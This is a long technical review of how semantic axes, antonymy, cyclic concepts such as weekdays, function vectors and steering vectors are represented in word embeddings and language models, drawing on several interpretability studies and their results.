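Even with the right sense, a word's neighbours may include its opposite. Word vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur, and "hot" and "cold" both occur with "water", "weather" and "drinks". The linguist Murphy defines antonyms as words that share all their contextually relevant properties but one. Luisto (2026) uses this definition in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* and finds that cosine similarities between antonyms look much like those between synonyms.

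This similarity helps isolate a property, because subtraction cancels what the two words share. But it also leaves a short difference vector, so accidental features of either word make up a larger share of it. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a difference of length 0.63, compared with 1.41 if they were at right angles.

Lucy and colleagues dealt with both problems by choosing the pole words from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and the contexts with a language model. They built 723 axes, with an average of 9.6 adjectives at each pole. They represented the adjectives by hidden states from BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. For each adjective, they collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, masked the adjective and had BERT predict it. They discarded sentences in which antonyms were more probable than synonyms, and kept the 100 in which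 synonyms were most probable. For example, "hot" would fit a sentence about coffee that burned someone's tongue better than "cold", but both might fit a sentence about ordering a drink.

To test an axis, they left out one adjective, rebuilt the axis from the others and checked whether the missing adjective fell on the correct side. They called an axis consistent if the left-out adjectives from neither pole scored on the wrong side on average. With sentences chosen at random, 393 of the 723 axes were consistent. Selecting the sentences alone raised the number to 436, standardising each coordinate of the hidden states alone raised it to 468, and doing both raised it to 512, which still left about 29% of the axes inconsistent. GloVe, which has no contexts to select, reached 503, so the more elaborate method had only a small advantage. Compass directions such as east–west were among the least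 consistent axes in every version, and the BERT versions also did poorly on lower-class–upper-class.

The advantage was clearer in a test on 300 occupations from Wikipedia. Three annotators ranked the methods by how well their top poles described categories such as sports or government. The best BERT method had an average rank of 1.97 out of five, compared with 3.49 for GloVe. The team then replaced every occupation with "person", so the methods had to rely on the context. The same BERT method still ranked highest, though its top poles were less intuitive.

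These scores measure association, so the thing a word refers to may not have the property named by the nearest pole. For example, health occupations scored close to "unhealthy", presumably because doctors work with sick people.

### A swirl in two dimensions

If antonyms differ in a single property, their difference vectors might have a recognisable geometry. "Oppositeness" can hardly be one direction, since hot–cold and rich–poor differ in different properties. Swapping the two words also reverses the difference vector but leaves the pair antonymous, so a linear rule is a poor fit for the task. Luisto trained classifiers to tell antonyms from synonyms, using a standard collection of pairs and five sets of word vectors, from Word2Vec to two OpenAI embedding models. When the training and test pairs had no words in common, logistic regression, a linear method, reached 47–52% accuracy and a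 small neural network reached 64–85%.

Luisto then plotted the difference vectors in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep nearby points close together, along with control pairs made by shuffling the words in the antonym and synonym lists. The points formed a loop that Luisto calls a "swirl", in which the real antonym and synonym pairs each lay mostly apart from their shuffled controls. The pattern appeared with all five sets of vectors and a range of UMAP settings. But it disappeared when UMAP compared vectors by cosine similarity instead of distance, or when Luisto joined the two word vectors end to end instead of subtracting them. PCA and another projection method, t-SNE, did not produce it either, and it was usually much fainter without the shuffled pairs. The larger OpenAI model was a partial exception, since its vectors showed visible structure under PCA and t-SNE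 and gave a clear picture without the shuffled pairs.

A two-dimensional UMAP plot cannot show that the original space contains a swirl, or that any axis runs along it. UMAP can bend and stretch the space to keep neighbours together, so angles and long distances in the plot have no fixed meaning. The pattern's dependence on the distance measure suggests a simpler explanation for part of it. Real pairs are more similar than shuffled ones, so their difference vectors are shorter, and cosine similarity ignores length. This difference in length could explain why real pairs separate from shuffled ones, but not why antonyms separate from synonyms.

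Classifying the pairs from their UMAP positions raised the neural network's accuracy to 85–97%. However, as Luisto notes, UMAP had processed the test pairs together with the training pairs, so the method used information that an ordinary classifier does not have. Luisto offers no hypothesis for the swirl.

### Different kinds of opposite

Subtraction treats all opposites alike, although linguists distinguish several kinds. Hot and cold are gradable, meaning that one drink can be hotter than another, and a drink that isn't hot may be lukewarm. An axis suits such pairs well, but a score near zero can mean either "lukewarm" or that temperature is irrelevant, as for "Wednesday". The middle of Osgood's scales is ambiguous in the same way.

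Alive and dead are complementary, since an animal that is not alive is dead. An alive–dead axis still has values in between, but they do not correspond to any state of the animal. They might reflect doubt about which word applies, or a context in which neither does. It is therefore unclear what pushing a representation halfway along the axis should do.

"Buy" and "sell" are converses, which describe the same event from two sides. If Ann sold Bob a car, then Bob bought a car from Ann. Turning "Ann sold Bob a car" into "Ann bought a car from Bob" swaps the seller and the buyer. A steering vector adds the same numbers to every hidden state, so it cannot swap them directly. At most, it could change how later layers interpret the verb.

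Some words have several opposites. "Right" is the opposite of both "left" and "wrong", but Word2Vec and GloVe give it a single vector. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) therefore built axes between senses instead of words. The team took 1,763 pairs of opposite senses from WordNet and averaged BERT's vectors for each sense over example sentences. "Coal" and "snow" then scored far apart on black–white as a colour and near neutral on black–white as an ethnicity. Participants who saw the top ten axes for an ambiguous word chose the correct one of two senses in about 95% of cases, though the team had picked the examples by hand. Associations between words distorted the scores here too. "Doctor" scored strongly towards "guilty" on the innocent–guilty axis, and Engler and colleagues suspect this is because texts mention guilty doctors more often than innocent ones.

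Other concepts have no clear opposite. One can subtract the vector for "Sunday" from the vector for "Wednesday", but there's no reason to choose Sunday over Saturday. The opposite of "blue" is orange on a painter's colour wheel, but yellow in the opponent theory of colour vision.

### Weekdays and months form circles

Suppose the seven days lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. On an axis from the centre through Wednesday, Wednesday projects to 1, Tuesday and Thursday to 0.62, Monday and Friday to −0.22, and Saturday and Sunday to −0.90. The point opposite Wednesday falls between Saturday and Sunday, so no day lies exactly opposite Wednesday. Tuesday and Thursday have the same projection, so identifying the day takes a second coordinate.

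In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped sparse autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time and plotted the results. Days and months appeared in calendar order around a circle in both models. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. The day and month circles scored high on approximate measures of this property.

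To test whether models use the circles, the team gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The team then took the hidden state at the word "Monday", moved the point on the circle to another day and replaced the rest of the hidden state with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state with one from a prompt about the other day. Moving the point to arbitrary positions in the plane indicated that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. GPT-2 also has circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to do this arithmetic.

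The evidence that the circle is continuous is weaker. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day in Mistral slightly towards the previous or the next day, which suggests that the angle also represents the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had similar effects. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the hidden state halfway to the next or previous day changed the time that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a separate early–late direction, outside the plane of the circle, changed it by one to two hours.

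The parts of the circle between days did not seem to represent uncertainty either. Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the hidden state towards the centre of the circle rather than along its edge. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than like points on a continuous ring. Part of the stepwise pattern comes from the scores of the weekday names themselves, and weekdays are already a discrete concept. They have not yet tested continuous concepts such as colour.

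Whether or not the circle is continuous, no fixed steering vector can move every day forward by one. On an evenly spaced circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday have a cosine similarity of −0.90, so they point in nearly opposite directions. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday would push it outside the circle and back towards Wednesday. Moving every day forward takes a rotation, which adds a different vector to each day.

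## How models turn a word into its opposite

An axis from cold to hot gives every word a position between those two poles. Finding a word's antonym is a different task, which requires an operation that takes "hot" to "cold", "cold" to "hot" and "rich" to "poor". Language models can do this. After a few examples such as "big → small", they often complete "hot →" with "cold". Adding the difference vector between two antonyms does not explain how they do so, because the vector that takes "cold" to "hot" would move "hot" further from "cold".

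### Why adding a vector cannot work

Suppose that adding a single vector v to any word's embedding gave the embedding of its antonym. Then

cold = hot + v

hot = cold + v

If adding the same offset v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", then hot = hot + 2v, so v = 0 and the two words would have the same embedding. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) use this argument in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* and extend it to longer cycles. Applying "next day" seven times leads from Monday back to Monday, so its offset would have to satisfy 7v = 0.

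No single offset v can turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", even if each result only has to be closer to the opposite than to the starting word. Let d = cold − hot. Then hot + v is closer to "cold" only if v · d is greater than half the squared length of d, and cold + v is closer to "hot" only if v · d is less than minus that amount. No vector meets both conditions. Tests of word-vector arithmetic can miss this problem because they usually exclude the query word from the possible answers. Antonyms tend to be close neighbours, so with the query word excluded, even v = 0 would get some pairs right.

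### A reflection works along one axis

A reflection can swap the two words. If u is a vector of length 1 along the cold–hot axis, the reflection is

R(x) = x − 2(x · u)u

Subtracting the component along u once would remove it, and subtracting it twice reverses it. Let the first coordinate stand for temperature and the second for everything that "hot" and "cold" have in common, with hot = (1, 2), cold = (−1, 2) and u = (1, 0). Then R(hot) = (1, 2) − 2 × (1, 0) = (−1, 2), which is cold, and R(cold) = (1, 2), which is hot. Applying R twice always returns the original vector. A reflection also fits the definition of antonyms that Luisto uses, since it changes one property and keeps the rest. Multiplying the whole vector by −1 would give (−1, −2), which reverses the shared part as well. (Multiplying a steering vector by −1 is a separate matter, because it reverses the push and not the hidden state.)

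The formula works only if the two words lie equally far on either side of zero. If hot = (3, 2) and cold = (1, 2), the mirror has to pass through their midpoint m = (2, 2), and the formula becomes x − 2((x − m) · u)u, which is the same reflection plus a constant vector.

Each kind of opposition needs its own axis. Reflecting "rich" along the temperature axis leaves it almost unchanged, because its projection there is close to zero. One matrix could reverse several axes at once, but the result may not be an opposite if the word has large values on more than one of them. Reversing sex turns "boy" into "girl" and reversing age turns it into "man", but reversing both gives "woman", which few people would call the opposite of "boy". A fixed matrix reverses the same axes for every word, so a general antonym operation needs a step that depends on the word and its context.

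### Attention heads that output antonyms

A blog post from late 2024 reports a search for attention heads that map words to their antonyms. A head's OV matrix, the product of its value and output matrices, is the same for every text, so researchers can study what the head would output for a given word without running the model on a text.

The search used 54 pairs of common words and their opposites, 108 words in all, each a single token in every model. It multiplied each word's vector after the model's first layer by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, and kept the resulting scores for the 108 words. A head's accuracy was the share of words whose antonym scored highest. Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

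The best head in Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, was correct for just over 60% of the words. Some of its errors were reasonable, such as mapping "loud" to "soft" when the list paired "loud" with "quiet". Judging by plots of the scores, 11 of the 13 models, which ranged from 70 million to 3 billion parameters, had at least one antonym head. In the other two, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, the best heads raised the scores of all words in the same category, including synonyms. Larger models generally had better antonym heads, but the largest Pythia and GPT-2 models scored lower than the second-largest, which may be because they spread the task over several heads.

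The eigenvalues of these matrices resemble those of a reflection. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies vectors that it keeps on the same line. A reflection has one eigenvalue of −1, for u, and the rest are 1. In almost every top-scoring antonym head, the largest eigenvalues were negative, with absolute values near 1 and almost no imaginary part. Neither a random sample of heads nor a head that predicted whole categories showed this pattern. The post suggests that the head reverses the directions with negative eigenvalues, while the other directions may preserve what antonyms share, such as "north" and "south" both being compass directions.

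An eigenvalue compares an input vector with the output it produces, so it has a clear meaning only if input and output use the same coordinates. But these heads also appear to translate from embedding space to unembedding space. In addition, a head in Pythia-1b can pass on at most 256 of the 2,048 dimensions, so it cannot perform a complete reflection by itself.

Negative eigenvalues might also arise because a head suppresses the word it reads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes heads that lower the score of a token if it occurs earlier in the text and previous layers already predict it. A head that lowers the score of the word it reads will tend to have negative eigenvalues, whether or not it also raises the antonym's score. One antonym head in Pythia-2.8b clearly did both. Suppression alone would not rank the antonym first, so it can explain only part of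 the pattern.

The post describes a direct test of the reflection account, which involved trying to isolate and manipulate the inverting directions. The result was inconclusive, possibly because the method ignored the translation between the two spaces. The post also reports an impression, not rigorously checked, that antonyms differ in sign along these directions more often than along random eigenvectors of the same head.

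The ablation test gave clearer evidence that the heads matter. The author ran four models on a list of antonym pairs, one pair per line, replaced the output of one head at a time with its average, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the second word of each pair. The head with the best antonym score generally had a very large effect, and in two of the four models it had the largest of any head. But a model also has to infer from the list that it should predict opposites, and some of the other important heads may do that instead of producing the antonym.

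### Extracting a function vector

Todd and colleagues studied how a model represents the task that a list of examples demonstrates. Their answer is a function vector, which they obtain from a small set of attention heads. For antonyms, the procedure works as follows:

1. Give the model prompts that contain several antonym pairs and a new word. For each head, average the output at the last token over prompts that the model answers correctly.
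2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that "hot" might stand next to "small". The examples no longer demonstrate the task, and the model gives the correct antonym less often.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The increase in the probability of the correct answer is that head's causal effect.
4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the team kept 10 of 448.
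5. Add up the average outputs of these heads on the antonym prompts. The sum is the antonym function vector.

The selected heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and mainly attend to the answers in the examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) identifies such heads using the same kind of score, averaged over 37 tasks.

To test the function vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the hidden state at the last token of prompts that contained no examples. At layer 9 of GPT-J, this produced the correct antonym 48.2% of the time. Adding a simpler vector, the average hidden state from the antonym prompts, reached only 24.3% at layer 12. The function vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', with a real word in place of x, it raised the rate of correct antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%. The rate rose from 2.4% to 52.7% even after "The word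 x can be understood as a synonym for", where a synonym would be correct. These percentages cover only words that GPT-J gets right after ten examples, so they measure how well the vector brings out an ability the model already has.

### Why this does not contradict the proof

The proof excludes an offset that reaches the antonym by addition alone. It doesn't exclude a function vector, which is added at an earlier layer so that the remaining layers process the result. Suppose a hidden state has three entries (t, s, z), where t is temperature, s is what "hot" and "cold" share, and z indicates whether the task is to find an opposite. "Hot" is (1, 2, 0) and "cold" is (−1, 2, 0). Let a later layer replace t with t − 2tz, which changes nothing when z = 0. If we add the function vector (0, 0, 1), "hot" becomes (1, 2, 1) and the later layer turns it into (−1, 2, 1). "Cold" becomes (−1, 2, 1) and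 ends up as (1, 2, 1). The same vector leads to opposite changes in t because the later layer multiplies t by z, which is nonlinear.

If the later layers were linear, adding the function vector would shift the outputs for "hot" and "cold" by the same amount. If the model would repeat the word without that vector, the original proof would apply to the shift.

Three findings from Todd and colleagues support this account:

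- The vector had its largest effect in early and middle layers and almost none in the last third of the model. A vector that contained the answer should still work there.
- The words with the biggest gains depended on the query. For "static", the vector strongly raised the probability of "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic". Decoding the vector itself with the unembedding matrix gives words such as "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", and "counterpart" and "lesser" hardly changed.
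- Function vectors also worked for cyclic tasks. A "next item" vector made GPT-J answer "Monday" to "Sunday", "January" to "December" and "a" to "z", where the model otherwise repeated the query. The vector does not have to move the weekdays round their circle itself, but only to make later layers do so.

Another of their tests is less conclusive for antonyms. The team built substitute vectors that decode to the same words as the original function vector. A substitute that matched the original on its top 100 words reached 4.8% accuracy, so decoding to those words is not enough to make a function vector. One that matched it on the entire vocabulary reached 39.6%, not far below the original's 48.2%. But a vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has words, so matching all the scores nearly determines the vector, and the second substitute may be close to a copy of the original.

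Antonym heads could do part of the later computation if the function vector makes the last position attend to the query word through one of these heads. Neither the blog post nor the paper by Todd and colleagues includes a test of this connection.

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, trigger the operation differently, by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix called a "conceptor", computed from hidden states on antonym prompts. In GPT-J, this reached 52.1% on antonyms. Adding the average hidden state reached 20.5%, or 31.2% with a general background average subtracted from it. This advantage doesn't show that antonymy needs a matrix, because the conceptor also helped greatly with finding a country's capital (82% against 32%), which involves no reversal. The later layers probably still do the reversing, since all eigenvalues of a conceptor lie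 between 0 and 1, so it can shrink a direction but never reverse one.

### Representing antonymy without causing the answer

The function vector for antonymy depends on the format of the prompts used to extract it, which suggests that it does not encode antonymy as such. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, ICLR 2026) tested seven relations, including antonymy, with open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. In four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the open-ended and multiple-choice function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal.

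The team then looked for heads that represent a relation in the same way across formats. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether prompts with the same relation gave more similar outputs than prompts with different relations. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads were in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but were mostly different heads. The top five of the two rankings had no head in common in any model, and the top 20 shared between zero and four. There was some overlap further down. In Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, the top 100 shared 13 heads, significantly more than expected by chance.

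To compare the two kinds of vector, Opiełka and colleagues used ambiguous prompts that gave three examples of one relation, then two English–French translations. When the first relation was antonymy and the query was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the team added an antonym vector.

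| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin French antonyms such as "sucré" and "doux", and an opening bracket begins a multiple-choice answer. The function vector therefore contained the language and format of its source prompts as well as the relation. Across relations, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

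Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They could strengthen antonymy that was already in the prompt but could not introduce it. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads that produce concept vectors might detect the relation while the function-vector heads execute it, or that they might be a backup that contributes little in ordinary use. Their selection method favoured heads that encode all seven relations, so it could have missed a head that represents only antonymy.

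Opiełka and colleagues conclude that abstract representations exist but do not drive the model's performance. This is another case where a direction that is good for reading a concept differs from one the model uses. The result also limits what the function vector explains, because the most effective vector for producing antonyms is closer to "give an English antonym in this format" than to "opposite".

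The heads behind a function vector may also have opposing effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied heads that responded to the answers in a prompt's examples in three small Pythia models. The main tasks asked the model to infer a numerical rule and label a new pair of numbers. Some heads supported the correct label and others suppressed it, and removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In Pythia-410M, one group of heads suppressed correct answers on one of these tasks and on countries and capitals, but supported them on antonyms. We therefore cannot infer a head's contribution to antonyms from its role in another task.

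Models show a similar conflict when they process negation, a related operation. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found components that process negation correctly even in models that often answer questions involving it wrongly. Attention in late layers favoured simple shortcuts, and removing it greatly improved accuracy.

### Using the antonym task to choose where to steer

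Niranjan, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *On the Limitations of Steering in Language Model Alignment*, tried to use the antonym task to reduce social bias. They measured which heads helped a model answer antonym questions and used the results to choose layers 3, 8 and 18. They then steered at those layers with differences between opposing concepts: equality and inequality, impartial and prejudiced, non-partisan and partisan. These vectors encode particular contrasts, not the operation of finding an opposite, so the offset proof does not apply to them, although the paper describes them as antonym-based function vectors.

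The evidence consists of three pairs of outputs, without scores. In the first, a Christian recruiter had to choose between a Christian man and an agnostic woman. The unsteered model picked the man, and the steered model picked the woman. In the second, about a criminal defendant, the unsteered text described him as a serious threat, while the steered text stated that he was not a party to the case. In the third, about a student election, the steered text described a Black male candidate as the first Asian-American woman to hold the office. Niranjan and colleagues conclude that steering shows promise for simple value-related cases but can distort facts and become inconsistent in complex ones.

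Three examples can show that such failures occur, but not how often or whether steering caused them. It is also unclear which model the study used. The paper names GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, but gives it 28 layers and 16 heads per layer, which are the figures for GPT-J. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers. There is little reason to expect the best layers for answering antonym questions to also be best for changing how a model treats people, and the study did not compare them with other layers.

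## How far semantic axes overlap, and how few dimensions they share

If we use kind–cruel, soft–hard and beautiful–ugly as coordinates, it matters how far they overlap. In Osgood's questionnaires, three factors accounted for most of the variation across dozens of such scales. Two studies tested whether axes inside language models overlap in the same way. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) examined token embeddings, and *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) examined hidden states partway through the model.

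### The survey and the axes

Both studies use a survey by Boutyline and Johnston, a modern version of a 1958 semantic differential study. In the survey, 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population, rated 360 words such as "army" and "city" on scales such as soft–hard. Each person rated only some combinations of words and scales, and each word averaged 24 ratings per scale. For the token embeddings, the team dropped 59 words that were not single tokens. They also dropped scales that nearly duplicated others, had too few antonym pairs or drew widely varying ratings, such as liberal–conservative.

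The researchers built an axis by averaging the difference vectors of ten antonym pairs, such as good–bad and great–terrible. In the embedding study, they first scaled each difference vector to length 1 so that every pair counted equally. A word's score was its position along the axis.

Hidden states depend on context, so Kozlowski and Boutyline put each word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each prompt and then over the four prompts. Preliminary tests had shown clear semantic structure at different depths in small and large models, so they used layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B, 30% of the way through, and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, halfway through.

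| | Token embeddings (2025) | Hidden states (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B | Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B |
| Words | 301 | 360 |
| Axes | 28 | 32 |
| Correlation with human ratings, by axis | 0.3 to 0.7 | above 0.3 to above 0.8 |
| Variance of word scores in three components | 40–55% | over 70% |
| Variance of axis vectors in three components | not reported | over 45% (3B), over 33% (70B) |

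Every axis agreed with the human ratings to some extent, but some agreed much more closely than others. A correlation of 0.8 means that the scores account for 64% of the variance in the ratings, compared with only 9% for a correlation of 0.3. Agreement was slightly better in the smaller Llama model than in the larger one. The hidden-state results were similar in Qwen3 1.7B and 32B. The embedding results also held in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters, though the relationships were moderately weaker.

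### Overlapping axes or overlapping words

Scores on two axes can correlate even if the axes are at right angles. If most kind things in the vocabulary are also soft, kindness and softness scores will rise together. The points (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 2) have perfectly correlated coordinates, although the x and y axes are at right angles. Kozlowski and colleagues therefore measured both the correlation between word scores and the cosine similarity between the axes.

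Across all 378 pairs of axes in Gemma 3 12B, the correlations between word scores closely matched the correlations between human ratings in the survey (r = 0.82 for the survey words, 0.73 for the model's whole vocabulary). The cosine similarities between axes also closely matched the human correlations (r = 0.76). Many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, whereas random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

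Golechha and colleagues' objection concerned near-orthogonality, so it does not apply to these clear overlaps, which follow what people associate with each other.

### Three shared dimensions

Kozlowski and Boutyline applied PCA directly to the 32 axis vectors. If those vectors were orthogonal and equally long, each component would hold 1/32 of the variance, so three would hold about 9%. The first three components actually held over 45% in the 3B model and over 33% in the 70B model. Modest overlaps can produce shares this large. If every pair of the 32 axes had a cosine of 0.2, the first component alone would hold 22.5%.

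The three components leave out more than half of the variance in the 3B model and up to two thirds in the 70B model. Some of the remaining variance must distinguish axes such as soft–hard and kind–cruel, and some is probably noise from the choice of antonyms, which averaging ten pairs reduces but does not remove. Three components are therefore not an adequate replacement for the 32 axes, although the axes overlap too much to be treated as independent measurements.

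In the survey, the components reproduce Osgood's three factors:

- **Evaluation** runs from words such as "fraud" and "thief" to "graceful" and "peace". The scales most closely related to it are bad–good and sick–healthy.
- **Potency** runs from "lazy" and "soft" to "sword" and "army". Its top scales are passive–active and slow–fast, which sound more like Activity, but the words at its ends suggest weakness and power.
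- **Activity** runs from "plain", "chair" and "box" to "tornado", "child" and "puppies".

Gemma's embeddings also have a clear Evaluation component, with bad–good as the top scale in all three model sizes. The second component, which Kozlowski and colleagues call "vibrancy", differs. Its top scales are blank–colorful and bland–savory, and it runs from "plain", "slow" and "base" to "spicy", "fiery" and "charming". The third roughly matches Activity, with "calm" and "slow" at one end and "rapid" and "danger" at the other.

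The hidden states show the same pattern, in which only the first component closely matches its counterpart in the survey. A likely reason is that PCA ranks components by variance, so it identifies a component reliably only if its variance differs clearly from the others'. Evaluation has a clearly different variance, but if the next two components have similar variances, small differences in the data can rotate them within the plane they share. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each new component has a cosine of 0.71 with both old ones and matches neither, even though the plane is the same. The survey and the model used the same scales, so the choice of scales cannot explain this mismatch, although it does affect which components appear.

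To allow for such rotations, Kozlowski and Boutyline used canonical correlation analysis, which searches two sets of dimensions for the combinations that correlate most strongly. They found high correlations on all three dimensions. The method tends to find some correlation in any data, but two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 32-dimensional space would average a squared correlation of only about 0.09. The models and the survey therefore share a three-dimensional subspace, but only Evaluation can be used as a named axis within it.

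### Spillover from one axis to another

Overlap matters for steering if pushing a word along one axis changes how the model rates it on another. In the embedding study, researchers moved a word's embedding along an axis by 35% of its length, then rescaled it to its original length. They then prompted the model to choose which of two antonyms from a different scale it associated with the word. For example, they moved "winter" towards "beautiful" and asked whether it was more "kind" or "cruel". They compared the probabilities of the two answers before and after the push, averaging over ten antonym pairs and both orders of the options.

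Spillover grew in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two axes. In Gemma 3 1B, the most closely aligned pairs shifted the answers by an average of about 10 percentage points. The effects were smaller in the 12B and 27B models but followed the same pattern.

The hidden-state study had a similar design, with a push of 33% of the hidden state's length. Kozlowski and Boutyline applied the push only where the target word appeared in the prompt, not at the last position, where the model predicts the answer. The push could therefore affect the answer only if later layers used the word's altered representation. The cosine between the axes again predicted the direction and size of the spillover.

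Pushing a representation along one axis changes its projections onto overlapping axes but not its expansion coefficients for those axes. The results therefore suggest that later layers compute something closer to projections than expansion coefficients.

However, the model might also infer one property from another. If a piano becomes more beautiful, a person might expect it to sound softer, and later layers could draw the same inference even if the push had no component along soft–hard. Cosines follow human associations closely, so both explanations predict the same relationship. The corrected vector w from the earlier example could separate them, because it raises one projection and leaves the other unchanged. Any remaining spillover would have to come from later computation, but neither study reports this test.

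Steering caused much less spillover in Llama 3.1 70B than in the 3B model, but its effect on the target axis was also about ten times weaker. Suppose steering changes the target rating by 20 points and another rating by 8 in a small model, and by 2 and 0.8 points in a large one. The spillover is ten times smaller in the large model, but it is 40% of the target effect in both. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the 70B model is mainly harder to steer. Its axes do overlap somewhat less, since three components hold 33% of their variance, compared with 45% in the 3B model. This difference is much smaller than the tenfold drop in steering's effect.

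Measuring effects as changes in probability can also hide spillover. Adding 1 to the difference between two logits moves a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.6%. In Qwen3 1.7B, many spillovers seemed close to zero because the probabilities of the model's answers were already near 0% or 100%. The cluster around zero disappeared when the researchers measured changes in logits.

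The angles between axes may also depend on the persona a model adopts. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) compares overlap and spillover across all 1,056 ordered pairs of 33 axes under liberal and conservative personas. It argues that adopting a viewpoint reorganises the model's representations.

### Whether to remove the overlap

Park and colleagues use a whitening transformation to remove overlap between separable concepts, which reduces off-target effects. Kozlowski and colleagues object that the overlap may carry meaning. When they whitened the embeddings, the average correlation between word scores and human ratings fell by about 20%. They cite a 1986 argument by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart that overlapping representations let a network generalise automatically. If the representations of "kind" and "gentle" overlap, whatever the network learns about kind people partly carries over to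 gentle ones. If the representations were orthogonal, the network would have to learn about each group separately.

The 20% loss is good evidence that the overlap resembles human associations, but weaker evidence that whitening makes an axis a worse measure of its own concept. People's ratings of kindness probably include a general impression of whether something is good, so a score that mixes kindness with goodness could match the ratings better than a purer measure of kindness. Whitening also amplifies noise in low-variance directions, which would lower the correlation even if the overlap were meaningless. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

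Another way to limit spillover, besides whitening, is to keep the original axes for reading and correct only the steering vector. If all 32 axes had pairwise cosines of 0.2, a vector that moved one projection by 1 and left the other 31 unchanged would be only 10% longer than the original axis. With cosines of 0.4, it would be 27% longer. The extra length alone is unlikely to make text incoherent, but a push towards "kind" that leaves good–bad, soft–hard and warm–cold unchanged may no longer correspond to anything people call kindness.

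Concepts also overlap when each is represented by several directions instead of one. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) represented each of three concepts by the ten main directions in hidden states from texts about it, then compared these subspaces in three models. On a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical), sentiment and depression overlapped by about 0.34, compared with about 0.19 for sentiment and political leaning. This ordering makes sense because sentiment and depression both involve positive and negative feeling. The absolute values are harder to interpret because the method does not subtract the average hidden state. One of the ten directions is therefore probably close to that average for every concept, which alone would give an overlap of about 0.1.

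### Emotion vectors without antonym pairs

All these axes start from opposites that a researcher chose. An alternative is to collect many examples, find the directions along which they vary most, and name the ends afterwards. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, where the researchers work. They built the vectors as follows:

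1. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences the emotion.
2. The team averaged the hidden states within each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average of all the emotions.
4. They removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral texts, enough to account for half of the variance there.

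The first principal component of the 171 emotion vectors explained 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15% and separated calm, reflective emotions from intense ones. If the vectors were orthogonal and equally long, any two components would together explain only about 1%. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, the first component correlated with ratings of pleasantness (r = 0.81) and the second with ratings of arousal, or intensity (r = 0.66). These dimensions resemble Evaluation and Activity, although the team used stories instead of antonyms.

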